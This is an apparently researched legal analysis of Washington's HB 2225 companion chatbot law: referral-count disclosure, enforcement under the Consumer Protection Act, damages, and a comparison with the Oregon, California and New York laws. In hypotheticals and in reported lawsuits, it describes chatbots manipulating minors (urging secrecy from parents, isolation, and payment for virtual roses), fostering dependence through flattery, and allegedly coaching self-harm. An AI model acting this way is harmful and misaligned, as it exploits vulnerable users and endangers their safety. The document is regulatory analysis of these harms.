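In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that connects people struggling with suicidal thoughts to someone they have chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up. A parent and teenager could set it up in advance, but the teenagers who hide their distress most carefully may be the least likely to agree. Washington's law allows such features but doesn't require them.

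### What does a published referral count reveal?

Operators must publish the details of their protocol on their websites and in their apps, along with the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The House committee's version would have required operators to report that number to the attorney general each year instead. The House restored public disclosure before it passed the bill, so families and researchers will be able to see the number, though they will learn very little from it about whether a protocol works.

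Part of the problem is that suicidal conversations are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI counted a million or more people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, but they were only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. When so few users are at risk, even an accurate detection system can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

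Suppose users have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot and express suicidal thoughts in 2,000 of them (0.2%). The operator's detection system flags 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The chatbot gives one referral in each flagged conversation.

| | Suicidal thoughts | No suicidal thoughts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
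| No referral | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The operator would publish the total of 11,780 referrals. Of these, 9,980, or about 85%, were mistakes, but a reader might take the total for the number of people in crisis whom the chatbot directed to help. The total also leaves out the 200 conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts and got no referral.

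A much worse system could produce the same total of 11,780 referrals if it caught only 1,000 of the 2,000 suicidal conversations and wrongly flagged 10,780 others. Improving a system can also lower its total. If the first operator raised its specificity to 99.9%, it would still make 1,800 correct referrals but only 998 false ones, and its published count would fall from 11,780 to 2,798. A journalist comparing the two years might mistake that drop for a sign that the company had stopped caring about users' safety.

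For most people, an unnecessary hotline message is a small annoyance. The same errors would matter more if the law required operators to notify parents. If all the users in the example were minors whose parents the operator could contact, the operator would send parents 9,980 mistaken warnings.

The count also depends on how operators define a referral, because the law requires the number of "crisis referral notifications" without specifying whether to count each message or each person. In Nepal and colleagues' test, a chatbot that repeated its referral after all ten refusals gave at least 11 referrals in one conversation, while one that never repeated it gave one. An operator could also inflate its total by showing a hotline number at the end of every chat.

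The law does not clearly limit the count of referrals to users in Washington, so one company might report a state figure and another a worldwide one. The first reports will be especially hard to interpret because operators must publish the previous year's number once the law takes effect in January 2027, but Washington did not require them to give referrals in 2026. The first number covering a full year under the law will appear in 2028.

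An extreme figure could still be useful. If an app with a million users reported no referrals, readers could reasonably suspect that its protocol did not work. The published description of the protocol may be more informative than the figure, because it could show that an operator only searches for a few words.

Companies sometimes publish better evidence voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65% to 80%. That figure at least concerns the quality of the responses, although OpenAI set the standard and measured the result itself. Operators could have clinicians check a random sample of conversations, including some the system did not flag, and publish the estimated share of suicidal users the system missed. Zuromski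 and colleagues want companies to work with crisis services to find out how many users make contact after a referral.

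## Who can enforce the law, and what can they win?

Washington's attorney general can sue an operator that violates HB 2225, and so can a private person who has lost money or property because of the violation. Washington courts do not count physical injury or emotional distress as such a loss, so a family may recover very little under this law even if a chatbot has seriously harmed their child. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone lost anything and can seek penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, but penalties do not compensate the family.

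### How a violation becomes a consumer protection case

Under section 6 of HB 2225, any violation is "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce" under Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), which makes the CPA's remedies available. The bill sets no penalties of its own and doesn't mention lawsuits. *State Consumer Protection Law*, a legal handbook, counts more than 120 other statutes whose violation also breaches the CPA.

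When Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA) became law in 1961, only the attorney general could sue under it. Lawmakers added private suits in 1970 to encourage individual citizens to enforce the act, according to the Washington Supreme Court's opinion in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* (2026). A law enforced through the CPA therefore allows both kinds of suit unless it excludes one.

Washington's law on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, excludes private lawsuits. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.030 Application of consumer protection act* has the same two sentences as section 6 of HB 2225, followed by a third that leaves enforcement "solely" to the attorney general. HB 2225 does not include that third sentence.

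### What a private plaintiff must prove

The Washington Supreme Court set out the five elements of a private claim under the state's Consumer Protection Act in *Hangman Ridge Training Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance* (1986). HB 2225 makes three of them easier to prove.

| Element | Effect of HB 2225 |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Section 6 settles this once the plaintiff proves a violation of HB 2225. |
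| In trade or commerce | Section 6 settles this. |
| Affecting the public interest | Section 6 settles this. |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | The plaintiff must still prove this. |
| A causal link between the act and the injury | The plaintiff must still prove this. |

Proving a violation may itself be difficult. For a safeguard that protects only minors, a family must show that the operator knew the child's age or that the chatbot was directed to minors. For most duties, the family must also show that the operator's measures were not reasonable, and much of that evidence will be in the company's records. A missing hourly notice is easier to prove from a transcript, but it rarely causes a financial loss.

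### Only economic losses count

The fourth element is the main obstacle for families. The Washington Supreme Court decided *Montes* on April 2, 2026, nine days after Ferguson signed HB 2225. Shawnna Montes had bought leggings for $6 because the retailer Aéropostale advertised them as marked down from $12.50, a price it had almost never charged. The court held that she had no CPA injury because she received the leggings she wanted at the price she agreed to pay.

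The loss can be small, temporary or hard to measure, but it must be economic. Personal injury, mental distress, embarrassment and inconvenience do not count. Chief Justice Stephens dissented and would have let Montes's claim proceed, but she agreed that personal injury and mental distress fall outside the Consumer Protection Act. Families who want compensation for those harms under HB 2225 will probably need the legislature to change the law.

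Medical bills usually do not count as an injury to "business or property" under Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), even though they are a financial loss. In *Ambach v. French*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 2009, a patient sued over the extra cost of having surgery instead of another treatment. The court held that a plaintiff cannot separate such costs from the personal injury that caused them and claim them under the CPA. *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, quotes the court's summary that when one act injures people both physically and economically, "courts generally refuse to find injury to 'business or property'".

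The price paid for a misdescribed service can count as a consumer injury. In *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift* (2013), a company advertised a minimally invasive procedure but, according to the patient, gave her a traditional facelift. The Washington Court of Appeals ruled that a jury could treat what she paid as such an injury, even though she said the operation had also hurt her physically.

Businesses may find the injury requirement easier to meet than families do, since the court has accepted even a loss of goodwill as an injury. A company whose companion app avoids manipulation could in theory sue a rival for drawing away its users with banned techniques, but it would struggle to prove that the techniques were why they left.

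### What a winning plaintiff receives

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090 Civil action for damages* lists the private remedies:

- an injunction, which is a court order to stop further violations
- actual damages, meaning the amount the plaintiff lost
- the costs of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee
- at the court's discretion, an increase to as much as three times the actual damages, with the increased award capped at $25,000.

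A private plaintiff needs an injury to business or property even to get an injunction under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA). Suppose a free app is telling a 13-year-old girl to keep secrets from her mother. If the app has cost the family nothing, the mother cannot use the CPA to make it stop, but she can complain to the attorney general, who can sue under the act to stop it.

HB 2225 sets no minimum award, whereas California and Oregon allow $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, according to BakerHostetler. Washington does set a minimum in its law on immigration services, which gives an injured person $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater (FindLaw, *§ 19.154.090. Unfair and deceptive act*).

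### A teenager who buys gifts for a chatbot

Suppose the operator of a companion app knows that a user is 14. Its chatbot tells him that it will forget him unless he sends it virtual roses, and over a month he spends $200 of his savings on them. HB 2225 lists such requests among the manipulative techniques it covers, so he has a good argument that the operator broke the law if it didn't take reasonable measures to prevent them.

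He has lost $200, but *Montes* gives the company a strong defense. He paid for virtual roses and received them, so the company could argue that he was no more injured than the woman who bought the leggings. The court quoted an earlier ruling that a buyer "manipulated into purchasing" something has not necessarily suffered economic harm.

The boy could respond that the court limited its holding to interchangeable consumer goods and to cases "without more", and that it compared the price of the leggings with their value. A virtual rose has no obvious value outside the app. He could also argue that he did not get what the chatbot promised, because the roses had no effect on whether it remembered him. That would bring his case closer to the misdescribed facelift. The court also noted that Montes had not tried to return the leggings, so the boy's parents would be wise to ask for a refund before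 suing.

If he won, he would receive $200, or up to $600 if the court tripled it. His lawyer's bill would be far larger, so the fee provision is very important. Stritmatter, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, says the provision makes it possible to pursue cases with relatively small damages. A lawyer could also try to bring a class action for every minor who had bought roses, but each claim would face the same dispute over injury.

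### A teenager who harms himself

Suppose a 16-year-old pays $15 a month for a companion app whose operator knows his age. For four months, its chatbot tells him that only it understands him and that he should not talk to his parents about his feelings. He then seriously injures himself. His treatment costs $40,000, and his mother loses wages while she cares for him.

The chatbot's messages match two of the law's examples, isolation and secrecy, so the family may be able to prove a violation. But the boy's pain and his parents' distress are not injuries to business or property. *Ambach* probably excludes the medical bills as well, and a company would argue that the mother's lost wages also result from the physical injury.

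The family's best chance of recovering money is a claim for the subscription fee. If the company advertised the app as safe for teenagers, the family could argue, as in *Williams*, that it paid for one service and received another. If that argument succeeded, the family would recover $60, or up to $180 if the court tripled the damages, plus attorney's fees.

The parents might also recover what they paid a specialist to retrieve the chats, since Stritmatter says that money spent investigating a deception can count toward a claim. The company could reply that the parents hired the specialist only because their son was hurt.

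A CPA claim could therefore be worth less to this family than to the boy who bought roses. The result would be much the same if the 16-year-old had died. That is odd for a law whose findings list self-harm and suicide among its reasons, but it follows from enforcing the law through a statute about economic losses.

### Other claims the family could bring

HB 2225 does not prevent a family from bringing other claims over the same events, such as negligence, product liability or, if a child has died, wrongful death. Those claims can compensate for physical injury and, in many cases, emotional harm. The family lawsuits that preceded the law relied on such claims.

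In a negligence case, the family would argue that the operator failed to take reasonable care. HB 2225 could help them, because Washington generally lets a jury treat the violation of a statute as evidence of negligence, though not as conclusive proof. In a product liability case, the family would argue that the chatbot was defectively designed or that the operator failed to warn about its dangers. The operator might dispute that a chatbot is a product. In either case, it could also argue that something other than the chatbot led the teenager to hurt himself.

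Such suits are already common elsewhere. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products. The group had already filed a dozen others in California, where courts have combined many of them into one proceeding.

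### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general's case is simpler than a family's because the state does not have to prove injury or causation. The state can sue an operator that broke HB 2225 even if every affected child used the app for free. A missing hourly notice, which would not give most families a viable claim, could be enough for the state to win a penalty.

The state also has better tools for finding violations. Under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), the attorney general can demand documents, written answers and testimony. The state could use these powers to learn how often a company's filters failed and what its managers knew about users' ages. If the state wins a final judgment ordering a company to stop, private plaintiffs can use that judgment as initial evidence in their own cases, with some exceptions.

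The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140 Civil penalties* sets the amounts:

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Such an act that targets or affects people because of a characteristic such as age | An additional $5,000 |
| Violating an injunction | Up to $125,000 |

The state would have a good argument that the additional $5,000 applies when an operator violates a safeguard for minors. Lawmakers raised the basic maximum penalty from $2,000 in 2021 at the attorney general's request, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Bob Ferguson, the attorney general at the time, later requested HB 2225 as governor.

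The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which HB 2225 does not specify. If an operator never gave hourly notices to 1,000 users it knew were minors, and the court counted one violation per child, the maximum would be $7.5 million, or $12.5 million with the additional $5,000 per violation. The maximum would be much higher if the court counted every missed notice. A court could also impose far less than the maximum.

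For many parents, a court order that changes the product would be more useful than a penalty. Washington's attorney general recently won a preliminary injunction against the prediction market Kalshi, after a judge found that it had probably violated both the state's gambling law and the Consumer Protection Act (CPA) (Washington State Office of the Attorney General). The state could seek a similar injunction against a chatbot company under HB 2225 and the CPA.

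### The eight states that sued OpenAI

States can already sue chatbot companies under their general consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia used those laws to sue OpenAI. Washington did not join them. Bernard and Hendrix explain that each state filed separately in its own courts, but the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages in their complaints.

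The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it coached users to hurt themselves, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Some of the alleged conduct resembles the manipulation that HB 2225 restricts. The states describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

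The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving AI. HB 2225 gives Washington no power over that kind of research.

OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

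The imperfection defense might be stronger under HB 2225, which requires only reasonable measures against most harmful outputs. In other respects, Washington's attorney general would have an easier task than the eight states, which must persuade courts that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive. A proven violation of HB 2225 automatically counts as "an unfair or deceptive act" under the CPA.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on November 17 Oregon sought $2.035 billion from the company for allegedly endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026)). Both cases are at an early stage, and the Oregon figure is only a demand. But in August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion over teenagers' use of social media, which shows that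 state suits can lead to large payments and product changes. Washington's attorney general has so far pursued chatbot safety in Character.ai's bankruptcy.

### Should private people be able to sue?

The Washington Liability Reform Coalition, a group that wants to limit lawsuits, asked Ferguson to veto part of HB 2225 because it wanted regulators to enforce the law. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, the coalition argued that letting private lawsuits define the law's standards "may create uncertainty for responsible actors seeking to comply in good faith", and said it preferred agency rules or coordinated enforcement. Ferguson signed the bill without changes.

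The concern is reasonable because HB 2225 does not define terms such as "knows" and "suggestive dialogue." Two judges could interpret them differently, and a small company might have to pay lawyers to defend carefully designed safeguards. An attorney general could instead publish guidance, warn companies and sue only over serious violations. New York's new chatbot law takes this approach and relies on suits by its attorney general, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

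But a veto of private suits would not have produced agency rules, because HB 2225 does not authorize any. Judges would still have had to decide what "reasonable measures" means in cases brought by the attorney general. To get the clarity it wanted, the coalition would have needed an amendment that let an agency define the terms.

The argument for private suits is that the state cannot pursue every case. Washington's lawmakers accepted that argument in 1970, when they let citizens sue under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), and they amended the act in 1983 to strengthen both public and private enforcement. The state's attorney general also seems comfortable with private suits. In *Montes*, the office filed a brief supporting a shopper's attempt to sue over leggings.

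HB 2225 seems unlikely to bring as many lawsuits as some fear. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that it copies the enforcement clause of Washington's My Health My Data Act, a health privacy law that many people expected to cause a surge in litigation. By March 2026, it had not. Chatbot cases could differ because they involve injured children and large companies, but *Montes* has since made it harder to sue under the CPA. Families with the most serious injuries will have more reason to rely on negligence or product liability, which the veto would not have affected.

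## Why were its protections for minors called the strongest?

The law firm BakerHostetler called Washington's protections for minors the strongest after comparing HB 2225 with the companion chatbot laws of California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Oregon. The texts of these measures support the claim for sexual content, manipulation and the frequency of reminders. Oregon's law is stronger on crisis response and on what an injured child can win in court.

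### Where the claim came from

BakerHostetler wrote in an article dated April 7, 2026, that HB 2225 "creates the strongest protections for both the general population and minors". The firm cited the hourly reminders, the limits on suggestive dialogue and manipulation, the coverage of chatbots directed to minors, and the right of individuals to sue. It was advising companies that may have to comply, so it compared what the laws require of operators and did not try to measure how much safer children would be. The article describes Oregon's bill as unsigned, so the firm must have finished its comparison before Oregon enacted the bill on March 31.

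Fisher Phillips called HB 2225 "the first legislation with prohibitions of this nature", referring to its limits on manipulation. This was true because neither California nor New York restricted manipulation, and Ferguson signed Washington's bill a week before Oregon's was signed, although Oregon's legislature had finished its bill on March 5, six days before Washington's did. The claim in the title of Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* is less well supported, since New York's law requires similar notices and, according to LexBlog, had been in effect since November 5, 2025.

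Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) describes Washington's requirements as the "most prescriptive" of the three West Coast laws, though it judges Oregon's the most prescriptive on crisis protocols. Calling a law prescriptive is different from calling its protections the strongest, because detailed requirements don't necessarily protect anyone. For example, requiring the hourly notice to appear in blue type would make HB 2225 more prescriptive without making minors safer. The Forum came closer to BakerHostetler's view when it wrote that Washington's limits on manipulation "may offer stronger protections for minors", but it added that they would be hard to apply.

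Oregon's law was also praised. In a news release from the Oregon Legislature, a state representative said it would put Oregon "in the leading edge" of responding to chatbot risks. Zweifel-Keegan called Washington's law a "prime example" of the new chatbot rules but thought Oregon's went "even farther" because it let people claim a fixed minimum sum. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* describes the Oregon bill as the first "with real enforcement teeth", but it was not the first, because California's law already offered the same minimum.

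BakerHostetler had few laws to compare. Maine, New Jersey and Utah also had chatbot laws by then, but these did not target companions, as National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) points out. A March map by MultiState showed New Hampshire as having enacted companion chatbot legislation. BakerHostetler omitted New Hampshire, as did Tobey and colleagues in their September list of states with companion chatbot laws.

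### The four laws side by side

The table compares the final text of Washington's HB 2225 with Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). New York's law, enacted in May 2025 as part of a longer bill, is the oldest and shortest of the four. California enacted its law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

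| | Washington | Oregon | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties toward minors | Operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Operator knows the user is a minor | No separate duties toward minors |
| Reminders to minors | Not human: at the start and every hour | Not human, and take a break: every three hours | Not human, and take a break: every three hours | Not human: at the start and every three hours, for all ages |
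| Sexual content | Sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue | Explicit images, innuendo, and suggesting that the minor engage in explicit conduct | Explicit images, and directly stating that the minor should engage in explicit conduct | None |
| Manipulation | Open list of eight techniques | Simulated dependence and romance, rewards that prolong use, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave | None | None |
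| Crisis protocol | Reasonable detection methods, including for eating disorders; referral; limits on content that encourages or explains self-harm | Evidence-based detection; referral; further intervention based on clinical best practices; limits on content that encourages self-harm | Referral; limits on suicide and self-harm content | Reasonable efforts to detect and address; referral |
| Reporting | Protocol and yearly referral count, on the website and in the app | Protocol and yearly referral count, in a public report by December 31 | Protocol on the website; yearly report to a state office from July 2027 | None |
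| Remedies | Private suits for economic loss, with actual damages that a court may triple up to a cap; attorney general's penalties | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general only, up to $15,000 a day |

BakerHostetler made two mistakes about these texts. It credited only Oregon and Washington with limits on content that encourages self-harm, although California's protocol must also prevent such content. It also wrote that only Washington exempts educational tools, but Oregon has a wider exemption that covers any software operating solely for education. Correcting the second mistake strengthens the firm's argument, because a school chatbot that Oregon exempts may still have to follow Washington's rules.

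### Sexual content

California's limit on sexual content covers only "visual material" and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. If an operator knows that a user is 14 and its chatbot narrates a graphic sex scene involving his character, the operator has apparently complied with this part of the law as long as the chatbot sends no pictures and never tells him to do anything sexual himself. Washington's limit on sexually explicit content includes text, so it plainly covers the scene. Companion chatbots communicate largely in words, so this is probably the most important advantage Washington's law has over California's.

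The difference from Oregon is smaller. Oregon restricts a chatbot from suggesting, as well as stating, that a minor should engage in explicit conduct. It also names innuendo and simulated romantic interest, but in a list of statements that would "lead a reasonable person to believe" that they were talking to a human. An operator could therefore argue that a flirtatious line is allowed as long as everyone knows that software wrote it. A family could answer that lawmakers named innuendo because they had already decided that it has this effect. The family's reading gives the words more effect, but an operator in Washington could not raise the argument in the first place.

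### Manipulation

Washington's list of manipulative techniques is longer than Oregon's and, unlike much of Oregon's, is not exhaustive. Oregon's law does not mention chatbots that encourage children to keep secrets from their parents, withdraw from their friends, come back for company or spend money to keep a relationship going. Some of this conduct might still break Oregon's law on other grounds. A chatbot that falsely tells a girl it will lose its memory of her unless she pays has probably made a "material misrepresentation" about its capabilities, which Oregon restricts. A chatbot that tells her not to mention their romance to her mother may break Oregon's limit on romance, but telling her to keep the secret is not itself a violation.

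BakerHostetler's summary gives less space to the areas where Oregon's law is stronger. Oregon restricts "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to keep a minor engaged. That describes the daily coins some companion apps give out, which don't fit well into Washington's list. Oregon also restricts statements that simulate the chatbot's emotional dependence on the user at any point in a conversation, not only when the user wants to leave, so "I'd be nothing without you" in the middle of a chat is more clearly restricted there than in Washington.

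The two states' rules on chatbot honesty are also closer than Gluck suggests in the Forum's comparison chart, where Washington is listed as going further because it requires safeguards against claims to be human. That is true for adults, but for minors Oregon requires reasonable measures against the same claims and also against claims to be sentient. A chatbot that tells a 12-year-old "I'm an AI, but I really do feel pain" has not claimed to be human, so a family in Washington would have to argue that the remark conflicts with the notice.

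The Forum found that Oregon had the broader limits on content for minors, but that Washington's approach to engagement was "significantly more expansive". These findings seem to conflict partly because the Forum classifies similar rules differently. It counts Oregon's limits on simulated romance and dependence as rules about content, but Washington's as rules about engagement. Across both categories, Washington's rules restrict more kinds of behavior, although Oregon's cover some that Washington's do not.

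### Reminders

Washington requires more frequent reminders for minors than Oregon, California or New York. In a chat lasting three hours and twenty minutes, a known minor in Washington must get four notices. A known minor in Oregon or California must get a notice that the chatbot is artificial and a reminder after three hours. California's operators must provide that reminder only "by default", so users may be able to switch it off. New York's schedule is looser for people who open an app often, because the notice at the start "need not exceed once per day", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). A teenager who opens a companion app before school, at lunch and after dinner could get one notice in New York and three in Washington.

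This is probably also the least valuable of Washington's advantages, since the experiments found that AI labels had little effect on people who already knew they were talking to software. California and Oregon also require the reminders to tell minors to take a break, which Washington does not. A 15-year-old who knows her chatbot is artificial may still have lost track of time, and she might not have thought of stopping. Nobody has shown that suggesting a break works, but it at least better suits the needs of a teenager who is still chatting at midnight.

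Operators could satisfy all three West Coast states with an hourly notice that also suggests a break. The Forum thinks differences between the laws could push companies to follow the strictest standard everywhere, in which case teenagers in Oregon would get Washington's hourly notices and teenagers in Washington would get Oregon's break reminders.

Only California requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". Parents may see this warning before their child starts using an app, whereas reminders during a conversation come after. But the warning applies to every companion chatbot, so it does not help parents choose between apps.

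### Which law covers more minors?

BakerHostetler ranked Washington's trigger first because only Washington protects both known minors and users of chatbots directed to minors. The Forum ranked Oregon's first because, in its view, "reason to believe" probably obliges a company to act on signs that a user is young. It considered Washington's trigger slightly narrower and California's the narrowest. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) also calls Oregon's coverage broader, but it bases this on a description of Washington's duties toward minors as depending only on what an operator knows, which overlooks chatbots directed to minors.

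If a girl tells a chatbot made for adults that she has just started ninth grade, the operator has reason to believe she is a minor, so Oregon's duties very likely apply. In Washington, her family would first have to persuade a court that "knows" covers this case. If a court finds that an app full of cartoon animals is directed to minors, Washington's duties apply even when the operator doesn't know a child's age. Oregon's probably apply too, because a company that builds an app for children has reason to believe its users are children.

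On the trigger alone, the Forum has the better argument. Oregon's wording covers the girl in ninth grade and most of the children Washington covers through its separate rule on chatbots directed to minors. Washington's rule still helps families in practice, because they can use an app's design and advertising to prove that it is aimed at children, without showing what the company had reason to believe about a particular child.

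Neither ranking accounts for which chatbots the laws cover. Oregon's definition applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a personal dialogue. A system that does only two of these isn't covered. Washington's definition requires only that a system be able to sustain a relationship. Before Ferguson signed the bill, LexBlog concluded that Washington's law "arguably has an even broader applicability standard" than Oregon's, and the Forum agrees that Oregon's definition is narrower.

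Which state protects a minor better therefore depends on the product. A 15-year-old on a dedicated companion app has a better chance of protection in Oregon, where the company cannot ignore signs of his age. If he uses a general assistant that remembers him but never asks an unprompted question about his feelings, Oregon's law does not apply, however obvious his age is. Washington's law probably covers that assistant, and he gets the extra safeguards if the operator knows he is a minor. No one has counted how many minors use each kind of product, so BakerHostetler's ranking is hard to refute outright, but the reason the firm gave is not enough to establish it.

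### Crisis response

All four laws require a crisis protocol for users of every age, but New York's requires little more than detection and a referral. Washington's law goes further than Oregon's by including eating disorders and by restricting content that explains how to commit self-harm as well as content that encourages it. Oregon's limit might not cover a chatbot that neutrally lists methods in answer to a question, because such an answer does not obviously encourage self-harm.

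Oregon's most important addition requires the protocol to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot will intervene further if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral. This addresses a weakness that Nepal and colleagues found in many chatbots, which stopped recommending outside help once the user refused it. Such a chatbot would meet most of Washington's requirements but might still violate Oregon's law.

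The weakness of Oregon's rule is that lawmakers did not define "additional intervention". The Forum asks whether operators must do more than offer resources. It points to a Virginia bill, never enacted, that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. That bill raised concerns about users' privacy and safety. An Oregon operator might satisfy the law by having its chatbot ask why the user does not want to call a hotline. The duty also applies only if the user is "continuing" to express suicidal thoughts, so it may not cover a boy who refuses help and starts talking about football.

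The law firm Baker Botts described three requirements in the Oregon bill that are not in the enrolled act, the version that went to the governor: that chatbots interrupt a conversation to deliver a referral, that minors get hourly reminders, and that operators report to the Oregon Health Authority. A reader who relied on that summary would have thought Oregon's reminders matched Washington's.

California's clinical standard may be narrower than Oregon's, although Mayer Brown groups the two as states that require evidence-based methods. California's law mentions measuring suicidal ideation with such methods in its section on annual reports, so the requirement may cover how operators gather figures for the state and not how a chatbot recognizes a suicidal teenager during a conversation. Oregon's law puts the standard in the crisis protocol itself.

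### Reporting

Washington requires operators to publish the same basic information as California and Oregon do, so the difference is smaller than it looks in Gluck's chart, which lists Washington as having no comparable reporting requirement. New York is the state with no reporting duty, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes.

California and Oregon require somewhat more. Oregon sets a yearly deadline of December 31. California requires operators to send their figures to its Office of Suicide Prevention, along with their procedures for detecting suicidal ideation and for stopping chatbots from responding badly to it, and the office must post the data online. Researchers could then compare companies in one place instead of searching each company's website and app, as they would have to in Washington. But California's system is of limited use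 because referral counts don't reveal much about how well a protocol works.

### What can an injured family recover?

BakerHostetler praised HB 2225 partly because it allows private suits, but this is where the law compares worst with California's and Oregon's. Those states let a person sue over an "injury in fact", which can include non-economic harm, and recover at least $1,000 per violation. Washington requires an injury to business or property and sets no minimum award.

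Suppose a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die. The chatbot gives no referral because the operator never built a crisis protocol, and he seriously injures himself. The operator has broken the law in all four states. In Oregon, his injury is grounds to sue, and his medical costs could count as actual damages if his family can prove that the missing referral led to it. California's wording supports a similar claim. In Washington, the family might recover only the subscription price under HB 2225. In New York, the family would have no claim under the chatbot law.

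A better remedy helps a minor only if the law prohibits what the chatbot did. If a chatbot in California pressures a 14-year-old to buy it virtual roses, the $1,000 minimum won't help him, because that state's law doesn't limit manipulation. Washington's law has the clearest rule against this, but its remedy is poor. Under Oregon's law he would have a good remedy, but he would have to show that the request for roses violated another limit, such as the one on misrepresentation.

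Oregon's $1,000 minimum for damages also gives companies a stronger reason to comply. Oregon's law does not define a "violation", and Morgan Lewis warns that claims could build up with each instance of noncompliance. Baker Botts estimates that if a court counted every message as a violation, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars and a class action tens of millions. Baker Botts compares the law to an Illinois biometric data law that led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. These are law firms' warnings to their clients, and a court could count violations more narrowly. But the same warning would make little sense in Washington, where damages depend on what the plaintiff actually lost.

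California and Oregon each provide for statutory damages of $1,000 per violation, but HB 2225 doesn't specify an amount. The Forum's publications are inconsistent about which states have statutory damages. The overview of Gluck's chart lists California and Washington, while the chart's section on enforcement correctly lists California and Oregon. *The Rest of the West* repeats both versions. Fisher Phillips also wrote, incorrectly, that operators in Washington face statutory damages.

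Of the four states' chatbot laws, only Washington's provides for suits by both private people and the attorney general, an enforcement advantage that BakerHostetler's comparison omits. The California and Oregon laws create only private suits, although they leave other legal remedies in place. New York relies entirely on its attorney general, and its penalty is calculated per day. If an operator there gave no notices to 1,000 teenagers for 30 days, and a court treated each day as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $450,000. In Washington, the maximum would be $7.5 million if a court counted one violation for each of the 1,000 teenagers.

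### In what sense was the claim true?

BakerHostetler's claim was fair if "protections for minors" means the rules that apply only to minors. In April 2026, none of the other three laws restricted as much of what a chatbot could say to a child. California's did not restrict most sexual text, New York's had no rules for minors, and Oregon's had no rules on secrecy, isolation or spending. Oregon's protections have a broader trigger, which weakens the claim, but the claim still holds because Oregon's law covers fewer chatbots than Washington's.

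The claim is wrong if it means that Washington's law best protected a child in serious trouble. A lawyer comparing the laws' sections on minors could reasonably leave out crisis protocols and lawsuits, which are not specific to minors, but both would matter to a suicidal 15-year-old. She would benefit more from a chatbot that keeps trying to help after she refuses a hotline number than from three extra notices that it is not human. If the chatbot failed her, her family would have a better legal claim under Oregon's law.

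Washington's protections were also not the strongest in effect that spring. HB 2225 and Oregon's law were still months from taking effect, so a teenager in Seattle had no rights under either, while one in Los Angeles had been covered by California's weaker law since January. Other states were also still legislating. On May 29, Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) announced that Colorado now had the "strongest" child safety law for conversational AI in the country.

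## Have later state laws gone further?

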